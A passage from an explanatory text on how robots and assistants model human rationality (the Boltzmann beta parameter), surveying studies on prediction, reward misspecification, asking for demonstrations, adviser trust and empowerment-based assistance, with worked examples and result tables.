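Suppose β in the kitchen example is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Three steps to the left now give a belief in A of 83%. If the person had first gone back and forth between two squares ten times, the odds would already be 10 to 1 in favour of β = 0.2, and the same three steps would give a belief in A of only 69%.

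A lower β also spreads the robot's predictions more evenly across the person's possible moves. If someone on square 3 wants a mug from A, the chance that they step right is 0.7% when β is 5 and 45% when β is 0.2. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point on a path where it estimates a collision risk above 1%, so it would send a robot through square 4 when β is 5 but not when β is 0.2.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying past each recorded walker. They compared their method, which estimated β, with versions that fixed β at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that was missing from the drone's model, their method kept the drone further away from them than the other two and still got it to its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that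 was not on the drone's list, their method kept about the same distance as the others and finished several seconds faster.

A recorded walker cannot react to the drone, so these tests leave out how people respond to it. The planner also measures a path's risk by its most dangerous moment instead of adding up the risk along the way. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

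*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation fast enough for groups. Their program draws 8,192 pairs of β and goal from the current belief and simulates a walk for each pair in parallel on a graphics processor. It can update its predictions about 125 times a second for one person, and it made 11 updates a second in a test with five people and 21 possible goals.

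In a real room, the robot was at first too cautious around several people because the predictions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still. Some near misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and real behaviour. People also adjusted their walking to the robot, which the model does not account for.

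More fundamentally, estimating β can treat a systematic habit as noise. If someone always passes the spill on the right, the estimate of β falls and the predictions spread to both sides, although a few more walks would show which side to leave free. A habit can even raise the estimate. The person who always walks past cupboard A to switch on a light takes three perfect steps towards A. In the example above, those steps raise the probability that β is 1 from 50% to 61%, so the assistant becomes more confident in a wrong model.

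### When no known reward fits

A low β can also mean that the person cares about something the assistant's reward functions leave out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used β to decide how much a robot should learn from a person.

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a table, and its owner wants the cup kept away from their body. The robot considers only two rewards, one for keeping the cup low and one for keeping it away from a laptop. The owner demonstrates a route around their body.

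| Route | Score if height matters | Score if the laptop matters |
|---|---|---|
| Low over the table | 1 | 0 |
| Far from the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Around the owner's body | 0 | 0.5 |

With β fixed at 3 and even starting odds, three such demonstrations make the robot 98% sure that the laptop matters. The laptop reward explains the route poorly, but better than the other reward does. If the robot also allows for β = 0, meaning that the rewards it considers don't help predict the choice, its belief in the laptop reward rises only from 50% to 53%, and it becomes 93% sure that β is 0.

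When β is low under every reward, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on with its task. They also suggest averaging over β, as in the example, so that the robot learns less from behaviour that none of the rewards explains well. Comparing β across rewards requires the rewards to have the same overall size, because doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling β.

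When a person corrects a moving robot by pushing it, the full calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions in a push and λ is the weight on effort. If $k$ = 7, λ = 1 and $u^*$ has a squared size of 1, the estimate is 35 for a push with a squared size of 1.1 and about 1.2 for a push with a squared size of 4. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, and a robot that considers only height will interpret the push as a very inefficient way to lower the cup.

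Twelve people corrected a real robot arm in four tasks. When the robot's rewards did not include what they were correcting, the version that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β. When the rewards did include it, there was no significant difference. Estimating β stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it does not teach the robot what the person wanted. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

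It can also miss the problem. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. From one starting position, some of their routes happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot confidently inferred that they were trying to avoid the laptop. A larger set of possible rewards makes such accidental explanations more likely, so the robot needs more varied demonstrations to rule them out. Bobu and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a low β whether a reward is missing or the Boltzmann-rational model itself is wrong.

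### Asking about what the person neglected

A demonstration may also say little about something the person does care about. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature of the task its own β:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

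where τ is the demonstrated route, $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of the last two affects behaviour. A weight of 5 with an attention of 0.1 looks the same as a weight of 0.5 with full attention, so the robot has to ask.

To decide what to ask about, the robot first uses a language model to remove features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations, since features that people attend to tend to vary little. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, which are labelled by whether the demonstrator attended to the feature. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations. When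 it learns from them, it gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

In a study of 12 people, the robot either asked for more demonstrations without explanation, first showed what it had learned, or named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned behaviour rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 with the other two approaches.

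This gain depended on weighting old and new demonstrations differently. Without the weighting, quality fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When all three conditions used the weighting, they did not differ significantly. The explanation may therefore help mainly because it indicates to the robot what the person was attending to, which justifies the weighting. Participants often misidentified the neglected feature after only watching the robot.

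The explanation did not significantly reduce workload, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it, the same number that preferred watching the robot. Merker and colleagues also told everyone in advance that all four features mattered and made sure the robot always named the neglected one. The study therefore does not test whether the robot can find the neglected feature in real demonstrations, or what happens when people neglect a feature because they don't care about it.

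### Learning how far to trust an adviser

An adviser's answers can also be wrong. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes the reliability of an adviser who suggests actions in the hidden state of a POMDP. The adviser follows the Boltzmann formula, and its reliability is the formula's β, which can be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The agent updates its belief about β by comparing the suggestions with its own observations. It can also spend a turn asking for advice.

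Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in a simulated game of tag against an opponent whose position is hidden. The table shows the average number of questions and the score per round. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Questions, random adviser | Score | Questions, adviser with β = 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | −10.77 | 0 | −10.77 |
| Assumes β = 5 | 21.57 | −15.01 | 3.19 | −7.05 |
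| Learns β, assumes it is fixed | 0.33 | −11.28 | 3.01 | −7.06 |
| Learns β, assumes it may change | 5.75 | −12.64 | 2.80 | −7.17 |

The agent that treated reliability as fixed soon stopped asking a random adviser and lost little when the adviser was good. The agent that allowed for change adapted faster when the adviser's quality shifted partway through, as a person's might when they tire. But it kept returning to the random adviser because it gave less weight to older evidence.

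An agent can also give up on advice too early. In a second game, each question took one point off the score, and the agents that learned β never asked anything, even when the adviser was excellent. An agent that assumed β = 5 raised its score with that adviser from 10.2 to 11.8. An agent has to ask for some advice to learn whether it is worth having, but the learning agents' starting beliefs led them to judge that even the first question was not worth the point.

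All the advisers were simulated and shared the agent's goal. One gave directions only when the opponent was near certain walls, rather than following the Boltzmann formula, but its advice still helped. A consistently biased adviser is harder to handle. For example, someone who remembers where the mugs used to be will point to the wrong cupboard every time. None of the five adviser types in the agent's model recommends the worse of two actions more often than the better one, so the closest match is an adviser who answers at random. The agent would learn to ignore this person, even though it could always choose correctly by doing the opposite of what they say.

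### Keeping the person's options open

Another response is to avoid inferring a goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning the influence that their actions have on what happens later. It measures this by the mutual information between the person's action $a^H_t$ and a later state $s^+$:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

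Suppose a person in a kitchen is equally likely to set off left or right, but a chair blocks the way to cupboard B, so they end up at cupboard A either way. Their first step carries no information about where they will finish. If the assistant moves the chair, their first step determines which cupboard they reach, so it carries one bit of information. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the chair even if it doesn't know what the person wants.

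This measure depends on what the person does, not on everything they could do. If they always go right, their choice carries no information whether or not the chair is there, so the measure gives the assistant no reason to clear the path of someone whose goal is completely predictable.

High empowerment over a long enough horizon mathematically guarantees a certain average reward if the person is Boltzmann-rational, can eventually reach every state and is equally likely to have any of a very wide range of goals. The average is over all those goals, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular person.

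The experiments paired the assistant with simulated people. In three *Overcooked* kitchens, it scored higher than an assistant that inferred a reward and one that acted at random:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline, since it did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The results show that empowerment can be useful in these kitchens, but not that it works better than good goal inference.

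*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested the idea with 18 programmers, using the coding assistant that writes only predictable text and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. 78% of them preferred it to a standard assistant. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. It made 38% fewer suggestions and never interrupted with questions. But predictable text is not always what the programmer wants. If many programmers make the same mistake, a model trained on their code may complete it.

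More options are not always better for the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that values only options would discourage them from having the child. Giving one person more influence can also leave another with less, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose options to increase.

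Having more options with an assistant does not mean having more without it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone-racing coach that shares the controls but aims to improve the learner's solo flying. It models learners with a β that rises with skill. It sometimes withholds help and lets them crash, which an assistant that maximised help at every moment would have no reason to do. In a study of 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

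### What each response needs to know in advance

None of these responses works without assumptions, but they require different ones.

| Response | What the designer must supply | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate β | The possible goals and how people act on each | A habit looks like noise, or like a goal on the list |
| Detect a missing reward | The known features and, for pushes, examples that they do and do not explain | A known feature happens to explain the behaviour |
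| Ask for demonstrations | A list of every feature that might matter | The feature is not on the list, or the person ignores the request |
| Learn an adviser's reliability | The value of each action, the possible types of adviser and the cost of asking | The adviser is consistently wrong, or the first question seems too expensive |
| Increase empowerment | What counts as the person's action and as a later state, and experience of how people act | The person wants fewer options, or is too predictable for the measure to register |

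The first two responses need no extra input from the person, but they detect a problem only when behaviour fits the model badly. Both would miss the error with the person who walks to the light switch before fetching anything, because three steps towards cupboard A fit the model well. Asking the person would resolve this, if the assistant is still unsure enough to ask. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment might clear the way to both cupboards, which helps whatever the person wants but leaves them to fetch the milk themselves.
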